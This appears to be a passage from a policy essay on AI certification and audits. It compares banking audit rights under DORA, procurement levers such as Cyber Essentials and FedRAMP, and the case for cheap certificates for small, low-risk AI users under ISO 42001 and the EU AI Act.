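Audit rights have a longer history in banking. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to secure rights to access, inspect and audit in contracts for their most important technology services. Under earlier European Banking Authority guidelines, banks could use suppliers' certificates and share the cost of joint audits, but they were not supposed to rely solely on certificates over time for critical services. Banks also had to check that a certificate covered the systems they used. Treating certificates as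 a useful first check, as these guidelines did, seems right.

A firm with ten staff can't demand an audit of a large AI company and wouldn't know what to look for in one. Buyers with the same vendor could share one test and one inspector, as banks do. Burnat and Davidson note that the parties to an audit may negotiate which data, measures and findings it covers, so a buyer with a right to audit can still end up seeing only what the vendor chooses to show. The contract should let the buyer choose the sample.

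Public buyers have the most leverage. Many Cyber Essentials holders first got certified because a government contract required it, so procurement rules do at least lead companies to get the certificate. FedRAMP's 20x programme goes further by giving the government the results of the checks themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes making its deeper audits part of public purchasing too, with the strictest terms in health and defence.

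### The case for cheap, simple certificates

Tying certificates to real safety work costs money. Small firms already pay more for certificates relative to their size, and they have no staff to spare for negotiating contract terms. If ISO 42001 required 900 hours of product testing, many small vendors would go without it and their customers would buy from larger ones, which might not make anyone safer. Young companies under Sarbanes–Oxley responded to heavier audits by cutting research. The privacy seal with the stricter checks developed a backlog and closed to new applicants.

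Much AI use carries little risk. A plumbing company that drafts emails with a chatbot needs a usage policy and perhaps a list of what staff shouldn't paste into the chatbot. Making the company prove more would waste its time and teach its staff that compliance is just for show. A cheap certificate at least gets the company to name someone responsible and write down which AI systems it uses. Cyber Essentials, which has five controls and a short questionnaire, is supported by better evidence than many schemes that are more elaborate.

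The AI Act broadly takes this view, since it reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk uses and scales its quality system requirements to a firm's size. The approach is weakest for small firms with risky products. A firm of fifteen people can sell hiring software that ranks a million applicants, and the vendor's small size does nothing to protect them. The Act accepts this in principle, because providers that use simplified paperwork must still meet the underlying requirements.

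A simple certificate can also be combined with strict checks on auditors. Rechecking 2% of certifications adds little to anyone's costs, and the only extra burden on an honest small firm is an occasional visit. Attaching a legal shield, an insurance discount or an automatic purchase to a simple certificate is dangerous, because each raises the reward for holding the certificate without raising the reward for testing the product.
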